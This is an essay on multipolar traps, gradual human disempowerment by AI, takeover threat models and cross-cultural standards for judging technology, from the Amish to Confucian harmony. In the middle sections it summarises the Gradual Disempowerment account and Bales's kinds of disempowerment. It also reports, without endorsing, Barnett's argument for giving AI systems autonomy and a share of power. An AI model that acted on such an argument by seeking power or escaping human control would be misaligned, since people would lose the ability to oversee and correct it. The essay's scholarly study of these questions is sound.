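In his poem *Howl*, Allen Ginsberg blamed the miseries of modern America on Moloch, a god to whom ancient worshippers reputedly sacrificed children. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the name for incentives that produce results everyone hates, as if a demon had wanted them.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700.

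If *k* farms are polluting, a farmer with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars, and a farmer without one earns 1,000 − *k*. Whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 from the extra waste, a net gain of $299. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off, and once they have all done so, each farmer's earnings have fallen from $700 to nothing. They may all have foreseen this, but no farmer could have saved the lake alone.

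Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. When people compete for one thing, such as profit, whoever sacrifices something else, such as clean water, gains an advantage. The others must follow or fall behind, and the advantage disappears once everyone has made the same sacrifice. The process can slow when competitors have enough money to spare to act on some scruples, when physical limits stop them from going too far (even harsh employers have to let workers sleep), or when people agree on rules and enforce them. Alexander fears that new technology will weaken all these restraints.

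*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that his gloomy conclusion would change if they were only 95% selfish. In the lake example, whether 95% is enough depends on the number of farms. Suppose each farmer values a dollar of someone else's money at five cents of their own. One farm's waste costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which the polluter would feel as a loss of about $50, far less than the $299 gain from polluting. With 6,000 farms, the same concern for others would just outweigh the gain. Slight concern for others therefore has the most effect when the harm falls on very many people, though people are also least likely to notice harm spread so thinly.

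### What steering takes

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out three conditions for steering the world as a whole. People with enough power must be able to foresee where new forces will lead, they must care about the distant results, and they must coordinate well enough to act.

The fish farmers could meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. The makers of CFCs lacked foresight until 1974. General Motors had received clear warnings about lead, so it mainly lacked concern. After 1974, governments met all three conditions well enough to phase out CFCs, which makes the Montreal Protocol one of the clearest examples of people steering a technology worldwide.

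Such successes are rare. People have deliberately tried to change the world's course by writing the American constitution, abolishing slavery and founding the United Nations, but all these efforts had important consequences that nobody expected. The world today probably has little in common with what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. This is partly because institutions outlast the conditions their founders had in mind, and partly because markets and arms races turn many small choices into large results. For example, ordinary people's demand for meat led to factory farms that many of them find repugnant.

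The essay calls a possible end to this situation the "Choice Transition". Deliberate steering would become strong enough to determine which new forces emerge, and would probably stay that strong permanently, since whoever controls what emerges can prevent rivals from arising. This would not require a single ruler or complete control over nature. A democracy with well-informed voters and quarrelling factions could achieve it if the factions could agree to block developments that none of them wanted. But an immortal dictator or a group of AI systems could also achieve it.

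AI could bring the transition closer by improving forecasts and making negotiation easier, but it could also delay it. A company today can often respect its owners' and employees' consciences without losing to its rivals, because conscience also restrains the people who own and work for those rivals. If AI systems ran the rivals, competition might make it much harder for companies to pursue any purpose except growth.

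### Assadi's evolutionary future

Assadi examines what happens if nobody ever gains that kind of control. In an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world somewhere hardly anybody would have wanted it to go. Assadi thinks the spread of farming is a past example.

Under this definition, competition has to be the cause, so a disaster that a single world government caused by mistake would not count. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count either, because the parties chose it. Elections and markets can exist in a chosen future if people set them up for a purpose. The difference between the outcome and what people would have chosen must also be large and lasting.

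Assadi deliberately keeps the definition free of value judgements, so an evolutionary future could turn out to be good. The baseline is what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, if they had been able to choose. It is a poor standard for praise or blame, because slaveholders were among the dominant actors of 1700, and a world that had developed exactly as they wished would count as chosen.

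Competition could also change what people value. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The most productive versions would spread, and over time they might lose any trait that didn't help them work, possibly including consciousness. Even if their descendants later stopped competing and chose their future freely, they would choose it with values that competition had given them.

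Competition does not appear to dictate very much in rich countries. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. If growth eventually reaches a limit and population catches up, people struggling to survive will have little to spare for their principles. Technology also now changes too fast for competition to eliminate slightly inefficient practices, which it would have time to do if technological change slowed down.

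Three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that people don't want but that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. Countries might create one by agreement, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%. The government would also have to last, because competition could resume as soon as it broke up.

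The second is strong coordination among independent actors. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey solved a real problem much like Alexander's. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They watched each other, so they needed no outside authority. States find it harder to check on each other. In 2015 a programming contest invited entrants to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but wasn't. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

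The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors. Some Andaman islanders could keep foraging as long as no farming people had ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may separate groups of galaxies just as completely.

Assadi argues that it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

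P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, so the ones below are only illustrations.

| What fails | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Strong coordination, given no world government | 0.6 | 0.42 |
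| Strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Someone with these beliefs should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. The second and third probabilities have to be conditional because the failures may have a common cause. If countries distrust each other too much to form a world government, they will probably struggle to coordinate in other ways too.

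The figure is a minimum because each condition only makes choice possible. A world government could still allow the competition to continue. But the bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If it were 80% likely instead, the bound would fall to about 17%. Assadi also assumes that humanity survives and that AI systems don't seize power first. A 10% chance that at least one of these assumptions is false would reduce the original 21% to about 19%.

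The formula leaves out ignorance, which Assadi mentions but sets aside. Suppose the chance of an evolutionary future is exactly 21%, and that in a quarter of the remaining cases people have the power to choose but badly misjudge the consequences. The chance that humanity fails to steer is then about 41%, and in nearly half of those cases the cause is misjudgment, not competition.

Assadi slightly overstates the case in concluding that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without a specific set of very confident beliefs. Someone who thinks each condition has an 80% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of only 0.8% on the probability of such a future. None of those three beliefs is extreme, though they are optimistic, since no government has ever ruled the world.

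### Hanson's opposite worry

Robin Hanson agrees that competition is unusually weak now, but he fears that it will stay weak. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humanity's great advantage is cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's behaviour and natural selection removes the cultures that work badly. Just as a driver on a winding road has to correct the steering quickly enough for the speed and the bends, he says, cultures need enough variety and selection to keep up with a changing world.

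According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that had gone wrong. The world also changed slowly, with population doubling about once in a thousand years, whereas the world economy now doubles in less than twenty. Nations have since absorbed the peasant cultures, a single global elite culture increasingly dominates the nations, and cultures hardly ever die. Businesses still compete and innovate, but shared norms that individuals can't easily change on their own may now drift with nothing to correct them. Hanson's main evidence of this drift is falling fertility.

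If this continues, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take over within a few centuries. If the Amish doubled every twenty years, about 400,000 of them would become some 13 billion in three hundred years. The trend is powerful, but it is unlikely to continue unchanged, because a group that large could no longer live as a small minority among richer neighbours.

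A LessWrong post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal culture, selection would be working just as Hanson says it should. The losses he regrets, such as liberal attitudes and several centuries of innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture that is dying out. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This makes adaptiveness instrumentally valuable only to people with such goals, and only if the surviving descendants would still share them.

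Hanson and Assadi therefore use different standards. Assadi asks whether the world matches what people would have chosen, and Hanson asks whether a culture can last. An Amish takeover would be a success in terms of selection, but it could also be an evolutionary future, because competition would have produced a world that almost nobody now in power would have chosen. A country that freely and knowingly chose to have few children would pass Assadi's test and fail Hanson's.

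Both could be right about the present, since a society may have too little competition to weed out bad customs and too little coordination to replace them on purpose. But their remedies conflict. A world government would reduce competition further, whereas Hanson considers splitting the world into many isolated cultures, or even reviving poverty, war and disease, though he says the harm would be severe.

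### From lost influence to catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could cause humans to lose control of society's direction even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending is equal to about 70% of American output, and payments for labour are equal to about 60% of it, so most businesses have to please human customers and attract human workers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. People also exert influence openly, through votes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. Its effects are easy to miss because no society has ever been without it. The nearest example of such a society is a state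 that lives on oil revenue and so can be less attentive to its citizens.

If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who write that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". People also can't count on one institution to protect them from another. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but it would no longer need its citizens, who would rely on it for that income.

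Jedlička finds this account one-sided, because all its feedback loops make matters worse. Hardly anyone in it notices what is happening and successfully fights back, although technological upheavals have often provoked organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation and stronger democratic procedures, but they expect a country that limits AI on its own to fall behind those that don't, so resistance would have to be international to succeed.

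Their last step, from lost influence to existential catastrophe, is the most disputable. In what they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't get food or shelter, which would plainly be a catastrophe. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that quality of life might not fall below its present level, but they still consider the loss enormous because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

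Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of their ability to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, but the terms also fit gradual change. For example, people who are rich but have no say in civilisation's direction are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

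Bales mostly leaves open how bad each loss would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites his distinctions to show that disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, argues that even a lasting loss of human power might be acceptable if it were peaceful. Landowning aristocrats lost most of their relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them grew richer, as did most other people. Barnett thinks humans could likewise prosper alongside more powerful AI systems. He adds that AI systems with complex minds and preferences would deserve consideration too, and that it would be arbitrary to deny them a share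 in shaping the future because they aren't biological.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the same aristocrats as a warning, because owning capital did not preserve their power. The history supports both points. England's aristocrats lived well after losing their dominance, but they shared courts, property law and often family ties with the people who displaced them. Russia's aristocrats had no such protection after 1917 and lost nearly everything.

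Barnett's objection shows that catastrophe does not follow directly from lost influence. To reach that verdict, a judge who cares only about welfare needs two more premises: that the systems in control would probably stop providing for people, and that the systems' own lives would not make up for the loss. The first is plausible if people's welfare has depended on their being needed. The second depends partly on whether AI systems can have experiences. Bostrom has described a technologically advanced civilisation with nobody conscious left to enjoy it, which a judge who cares about sentience has no reason to welcome. Someone who values human self-government for its own sake needs neither premise, but has to explain why the government must be human.

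### Is it bad that nobody chose?

One possible objection to unsteered change in general is that people who live under arrangements nobody chose are not fully governing themselves, even if they are comfortable. But a generation that steers successfully may take self-government away from the next. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned that if one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, "all men who live after it are the patients of that power".

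The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored this worry in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). Some people fear that an AI system whose values differed slightly from ours would create a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to other people, whose values also differ from ours. Anyone who follows it consistently has a reason to want control of the future for themselves and to distrust everyone else who seeks it. Carlsmith still sees room for people to influence the future, but he wants them to do so with tolerance, pluralism and respect for other agents' boundaries. Self-government is therefore a good reason to prevent outcomes that would leave later generations with fewer choices, such as a dead lake or a permanent tyranny, but a much weaker reason to choose their future for them.

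Unsteered change might also be bad because it tends to have worse results. Competition favours whatever is good at winning, which, as Assadi points out, is different from being morally desirable. The strongest reply comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he considered what happens when tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of people who know nothing about the cause use less of it or switch to something else. No planner could give them all the right instructions, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among them. Hayek thought many of the most valuable human institutions had grown out of people's actions in this way, without anyone designing them.

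The tin users do well because each pays a price that reflects how much others want the tin. The fish farmers pay nothing for polluting their lake, so the same freedom ruins them all. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices could not deal with some harms, such as factory smoke and the effects of deforestation. His argument is strong against planning an economy in detail, but much weaker against a rule that every farm must run a filter. A judge who finds that nobody chose a result should therefore ask whether the people who caused the harm had to pay for it, because the lack of a plan is a weak complaint if they did.

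A third reason is accountability. Voters can dismiss a minister who ruins a lake, but not a thousand fish farmers who each did very little of the damage. Steering provides accountability only if other people can remove whoever steers. In Caplan's permanent world tyranny, the rulers would steer society thoroughly, but their subjects would have no way to hold them to account.

This risk could be serious. With the same numbers as before, raising the chance of a world government from 30% to 50% would cut the 21% bound to 15%. But if a third of world governments turned into lasting tyrannies, the chance of such a tyranny would rise from 10% to almost 17%. That rise is slightly larger than the fall in the bound, and a lasting tyranny is certainly bad, whereas an evolutionary future may not be. Assadi considers multilateral coordination more promising for this reason, though he doubts that anyone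 can do much about the problem. If competition matters so much because leaders' decisions have little effect, even good decisions may not stop it.

### Who sets the pace of AI?

In 2026 people in the United States disputed who should steer AI. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. The companies' problem resembles the fish farmers', since a company that slows down alone may lose ground to the others.

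Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. In November he set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

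David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than small rivals can. But the race could be harmful even if the charge is true, and if the plan were rejected, the companies least willing to wait would set the pace. It matters less that an AI company's chief executive proposed the rules than whether officials independent of the industry could use them to stop one of Anthropic's own training runs.

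## Whether the standards hold for every society

Most writers who judge technology by stability, coherence, wisdom or steering have lived in Europe or North America. When they apply these standards elsewhere, or to humanity as a whole, they may only be measuring how far other people share their priorities.

### Two meanings of "universal"

People call a standard universal when every society holds it, but also when it is valid for every society, whether or not people there accept it. Surveys and fieldwork can show who holds a standard, but only ethical argument can show whether it is valid.

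For most of recorded history nearly every large society permitted some form of slavery, so wide agreement can be wrong. Disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right, either. In the 1850s doctors disagreed about whether cholera came from foul air or dirty water, but dirty water was spreading it all the same. A relativist will answer that, unlike diseases, values have no underlying facts to discover. That may be so, but a survey can't show it, because relativists and their opponents could both accept any pattern of answers.

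The evidence is still useful. If societies with little contact all arrive at the same standard, it may well meet a need that all people share. And a judge who knows that a community rejects a standard will have to defend it there instead of taking it for granted.

### What people say they value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators asked people to rate how important dozens of items, such as family security and social power, were as guiding principles in their lives, and grouped the items into ten basic values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. The ten values ranked in much the same order nearly everywhere. Benevolence, self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all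 people and for nature) ranked highest, followed by security, conformity, achievement and hedonism, with stimulation, tradition and power lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the worldwide pattern.

That is more agreement than most people would expect, but a correlation of 0.80 still allows large differences. If a country ranked tradition fourth instead of ninth and kept the other nine values in the usual order, its ranking would still have a correlation of 0.82 with the usual one. National averages also hide the values of minorities. The Amish make up roughly one American in a thousand, so their attachment to tradition barely affects the American average.

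Schwartz's respondents rated principles for their own lives, and someone may care a great deal about security at home without judging whole societies by it. The World Values Survey, conducted in more than 120 societies since 1981, is more relevant because its interviewers ask about possible changes in people's way of life. One of these is "more emphasis on the development of technology", and people say whether it would be good, bad or something they don't mind. In the 2010–2014 wave, 69% of the 86,099 people who answered chose "good" and 7% chose "bad", according to IHSN's *Future changes*, an entry in a survey catalogue. The share choosing "good" was also 69% in the previous wave, excluding people who gave no answer.

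The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* gives 2024 to 2026 as the planned dates of the current wave, so the latest answers from many countries come from the wave of 2017 to 2022. These are unweighted results from seven of them:

| Country and year | Good thing | Don't mind | Bad thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2018 | 85% | 5% | 9% |
| Bangladesh, 2018 | 80% | 15% | 1% |
| Indonesia, 2018 | 69% | 14% | 16% |
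| United States, 2017 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Cyprus, 2019 | 55% | 25% | 18% |
| Netherlands, 2022 | 48% | 30% | 8% |
| New Zealand, 2020 | 41% | 46% | 8% |

Approval of "more emphasis on technology" was twice as high in the World Values Survey (2023) sample for Jordan as in the World Values Survey (2024) sample for New Zealand. New Zealanders were no more hostile to technology than Jordanians, but they were far more likely not to mind. One explanation is that the two groups had different baselines. More emphasis on technology may mean a better hospital to someone who lacks a good one, but another telephone to someone who already has most of what they need.

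### What the wording can hide

People can answer that question without giving anything up. When interviewers in the 1990s asked people to choose between high technology and tradition, only 53% chose technology and 47% chose tradition, by VoxDash's count of the World Values Survey's third wave. The list of countries was different then, which may explain part of the gap between the two questions. Pew Research Center (2023) published answers to a similar question, whether a country will be better off sticking to its traditions or being open to changing them. In 2020, 38% of Americans preferred to stick to tradition, and the share in the other surveys Pew listed ranged from 21% to 58%.

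A broad word like "technology" can also hide objections to particular machines. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) reports, in the first Greek results from the current wave, that about one person in three thought artificial intelligence was bad for humanity.

Worry about science may not be a single attitude. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Public Face of Science Across the World* grouped survey items from 54 countries into a hopeful set and a worried set, which included the complaints that science breaks down ideas of right and wrong and that people rely too much on science and too little on faith. Answers to the hopeful items varied together more closely (0.74 on a common measure with a maximum of 1) than answers to the worried items (0.55). People who share a hope for better health and more opportunity may be uneasy for different reasons, which a single "anti-science"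 score would obscure.

### Sixty societies and twelve countries

Anthropologists' records cover people whom survey interviewers rarely meet. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the records of 60 societies, from hunter-gatherer bands to modern states, for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour. They chose these seven because, in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, each is a way of cooperating or limiting conflict. Three coders worked through 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

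Of the 962 judgements found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an observer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. Even there, respect for property was praised in seven other paragraphs.

| Behaviour | Societies with a favourable judgement, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
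| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 |

The figure for fairness is low partly because the coders used a strict definition that excluded general praise for sharing. But the records have a gap on fairness for 51 societies, and that gap is not evidence that they approved of it. The method also favoured positive results, because the phrase "property rights" in an ethnographer's text was enough to count as approval.

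Curry and colleagues conclude that the seven are plausible candidates for universal moral rules, and they find no support for extreme relativism. That is a fair conclusion about which rules people hold. But they could not measure how strongly each society held a rule, and they had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, some putting family ahead of the group and others the reverse. Verdicts on technology often depend on these rankings. A factory that draws young people away from their parents but makes the nation richer helps the group and harms the family, so two societies that value loyalty to both may reach opposite verdicts on it.

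Of the four structural standards, only wisdom has been compared directly across cultures, and the comparison concerns wise people rather than wise societies. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024), Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues asked more than 2,600 people to imagine someone facing a hard choice with no clear right answer. Participants compared characters such as a scientist, a teacher, a politician and a 12-year-old on 19 traits, then rated how wise each one was.

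The researchers grouped their samples into eight regions, and two clusters of characteristics appeared in all of them. One was reflection, which included thinking logically, controlling emotion and using past experience. The other was social and emotional awareness, which included caring about others' feelings and admitting that one might be wrong. Reflection correlated more strongly with wisdom (0.47) than social and emotional awareness did (0.23). When two characters seemed equally unreflective, people rated the more caring one as *less* wise. Only characters high on both clusters got the highest ratings.

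Rudnev and colleagues had expected larger cultural differences, so the result deserves some weight. However, their samples were not representative, and those from Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru consisted of students. They also wrote the questionnaire in English, where "understanding" can mean either grasping a fact or sympathising with a person, while the nearest Chinese word has a different range of meanings. Teams of linguists and anthropologists checked the translations, but they could not provide an exact equivalent where a language had none.

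The researchers excluded one of the 19 characteristics from their main analysis, which was to step back from a situation and let it unfold. It had little connection with either cluster, and it described inaction when the question was about what someone would do. But Daoist writers in ancient China thought that knowing when not to act was central to wisdom. Researchers can find agreement about the characteristics on a questionnaire and still miss those that another tradition would have included.

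### Goods that help with any aim

None of this shows what every society *ought* to value. The best argument on that question starts with goods that help people whatever their aims, so nobody has to give up those aims to accept it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that are useful whatever a person wants from life. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. A person who did not yet know whether they would become a monk or a merchant would still want freedom of religion and some money. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are not equally useful for every way of life. They suit people with individual plans better than people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of community. Rawls's partial answer was that nobody has to accept more wealth than they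 want. He later based the list on what free and equal citizens of a democracy need, a narrower claim than one about all rational people.

MacAskill applies the idea to whole societies in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*. He proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people want, and suggests five:

- a very low risk of catastrophe
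- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that cost more than anyone wins
- the ability to benefit from trade
- technological capability, and the science behind it
- material abundance

MacAskill also lists conditions that would help a society steer its future. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. A society with enough of all this would be a viatopia. He formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. He wants the idea to be useful to people with many moral outlooks, and he calls the list provisional.

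### Is the list neutral?

A low risk of catastrophe comes closest to being neutral between societies, since a monastery, a trading city and a band of foragers can all be wiped out. A sect that longs for the end of the world would disagree, but it would struggle to justify imposing that end on everyone else. Avoiding war is nearly as neutral. Many societies admire bravery in battle, but most of them can do so without wanting more wars.

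Trade is more divisive. Japan's rulers tightly restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries from the 1630s, partly to keep out Christianity, which they saw as a threat to their rule. Being able to trade does not force anyone to do so, but once some people in a society can profit from trade, they have a reason to oppose restrictions on it.

Technological capability has a similar problem, and more of it may also make a society less likely to survive. This would happen if Bostrom is right about "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. So although knowledge is useful for nearly every aim, more of it is not always better.

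Rawls's answer to Nagel fails in conditions of abundance. Although a monk can refuse a legacy and stay as poor as he wishes, a community can't so easily refuse the wealth of the society around it, because that wealth raises the price of land and changes what the community's children see and want. Many Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have given up farming partly because farmland there has become expensive.

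The conditions for steering are even less neutral. Keeping options open suits people who think the best way of life has yet to be found. Villagers who believe their ancestors found it have little reason to want a wide variety of futures, and if their children grow up with every option open, they may not choose the village's way of life. Reflection has wider support. A disciple of Confucius says in the *Analects* that he examines himself every day, but he examines whether he has been loyal, trustworthy and faithful to what he learned, not whether to live by some other teaching. A Buddhist who thinks people should quieten many of their desires may doubt the value of a decision process that helps everyone get what they value. If the arrangements are too stable to overturn, a community that rejects them cannot escape them.

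MacAskill can reply that even the most settled community might be mistaken, and that open options let it correct itself. I think this gives outsiders a good reason to keep the community's options open, but it is a weaker reason for the community itself, which does not see its tradition as something to be tested.

The better reply is that a community devoted to restraint still needs safety, enough land and income to live on, and neighbours who leave it alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described such a world, in which many communities follow their own visions of a good life, none can impose its vision on the rest, and people can leave whenever they wish. MacAskill counts this "meta-utopia" as one possible form of viatopia. It is not perfectly neutral, because it excludes any community whose vision requires converting everybody or preventing its members from leaving. But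 it requires much less than abundance and endless choice, and a far wider range of societies could accept it.

Even this shorter list isn't enough to judge whether a society has gone well, because goods that help with any aim also help with bad ones. A slaveholding empire would benefit from wealth, good coordination and a low risk of collapse. Primary goods measure what a society is able to do, so judging what it actually does requires another standard.

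### How the Amish decide

The Amish have a procedure for restraining technology and don't simply refuse it. They are Christian communities, descended from Swiss and German Anabaptists, who live mainly in the United States. Each church district of perhaps 25 to 40 families has its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules for daily life, so what one district forbids another may allow.

A new device usually arrives when somebody starts using it. The ministers may object at once, or wait to see how it affects the household and its neighbours. Bishops from nearby districts discuss difficult cases. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers go through the rules at a meeting of the whole district, and every baptised man and woman says whether they accept them. If members seriously disagree, the district can postpone communion until they have made peace. It can also tell people to give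 up a device they have been using for years.

Some Amish families in Lancaster County had telephones at home in the early twentieth century, but around 1910 their leaders told them to take the telephones out. Members worried about gossip and about calls replacing visits. People still needed to reach a doctor, so from the 1930s the church began to tolerate shared telephones in small sheds away from the house. Members could then make calls without having incoming ones interrupt meals at home. Similarly, members may ride in a neighbour's car but may not own one, because a family with a car can shop, work and make friends far from its own district.

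An economist would judge a telephone by what it saves and what it costs, while the Amish consider whether people who have it will still depend on one another. They value convenience, which is why they allow telephones in sheds, but it does not outweigh the life of the church.

The Amish do very well by the standard of steering. They notice how a technology is changing their lives, consider whether they want that change, and can reverse a decision. Dallas has never made a comparable decision about the car. But the Amish prize *Gelassenheit*, a yielding of the self to God and the community, and they don't steer to keep every future open or to let each person realise their own values. Members who break the rules and won't repent face shunning, and only men can be ministers. A community can therefore steer well while rejecting much of the rest of MacAskill's list.

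The Amish also depend on outsiders to drive them, run hospitals and defend the country. Their example shows that a community that limits its use of technology can flourish inside a rich and tolerant society, but it's poor evidence about what would happen if the whole society lived that way.

The hardest objection concerns Amish children, whose schooling normally ends after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not make Amish parents keep their children in school longer. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had not considered whether the children wanted more education. An Amish teenager may leave before baptism without being shunned. But a teenager with eight years of schooling and few friends outside the community has a narrower choice than Nozick's account suggests.

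### Harmony and cosmotechnics

Confucian thinkers offer harmony (*he*) as a standard, which resembles coherence but goes further. An early account appears in the *Zuozhuan*, a Chinese chronicle, where the minister Yan Ying tells his duke that harmony is like a soup in which the cook balances fish with vinegar, salt and plums. He compares a courtier who merely agrees with the duke to someone who seasons water with more water. A good minister, he says, points out what is wrong in a plan the duke likes and what is right in one the duke dislikes.

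So harmony needs difference, but it requires more than the fair hearing that Hampshire wanted. A Confucian hopes that each person, by acting well as a parent, child, friend or official, will improve the others and the whole. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argued in 2012 that an ethics of technology could start from these roles and relationships. For example, a well-equipped nursing home may keep an old man healthier than his daughter could, which is an improvement by an outcome standard such as health. A Confucian might still see a loss if she stops caring for him, because caring for her father is part of being his daughter.

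Rulers can abuse this standard. After the Chinese government adopted the slogan of a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, internet users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised". Yan Ying's comparison of harmony to soup is a good argument against such censorship, because a soup needs different ingredients and the censors were removing different views. A more ordinary danger is that the standard can be unfair to the daughter, who may have had a job that she loved. Families have often expected far more such care from daughters than from sons.

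Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, raises a deeper doubt about judging "technology" everywhere by one standard. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that technology is not a single thing that societies have more or less of. All societies make tools, but each culture's tools belong to its view of the cosmos and of how to live in it. He calls this "cosmotechnics", the uniting of the cosmic and moral orders through technical activity.

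One of his examples is the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, whose knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years. The butcher explains that he cares about the Way, which goes beyond skill, and lets the blade follow the spaces between the joints. In the same book, an old gardener carries water to his plants in a pitcher. A passing disciple of Confucius tells him about a device that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows of it, but says that people who use machines develop machine-like hearts, and that he would be ashamed to use one.

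Hui thinks China lost much of this way of thinking after its defeats in the Opium Wars. Reformers hoped to import Western ships and guns while keeping Chinese thought at the core of society. In his view, they failed because a technology brings a way of seeing the world with it. If he is right, "technological capability" on MacAskill's list is not a neutral good that any society can adopt for its own ends.

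Hui's argument works better against the idea that all societies progress along a single path than against common standards. A vaccine protects a Daoist and a physicist equally well, and both have reason to want their children to live. Hui says much less about what a modern Chinese cosmotechnics would look like in a power station or a hospital. He also warns that the search for local ways of thinking can turn into nationalism. That is a danger only if some standard applies even to nations that don't accept it.

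### Are norms arbitrary?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, who compared society to a quilt, go further than Hui by extending the argument to reasoning itself. Their *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that people mostly act by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. Someone at a funeral, for example, works out what a person like them does in a situation like this, usually without noticing, rather than calculating the best thing to do. Other people's smiles, frowns and punishments keep the pattern in place.

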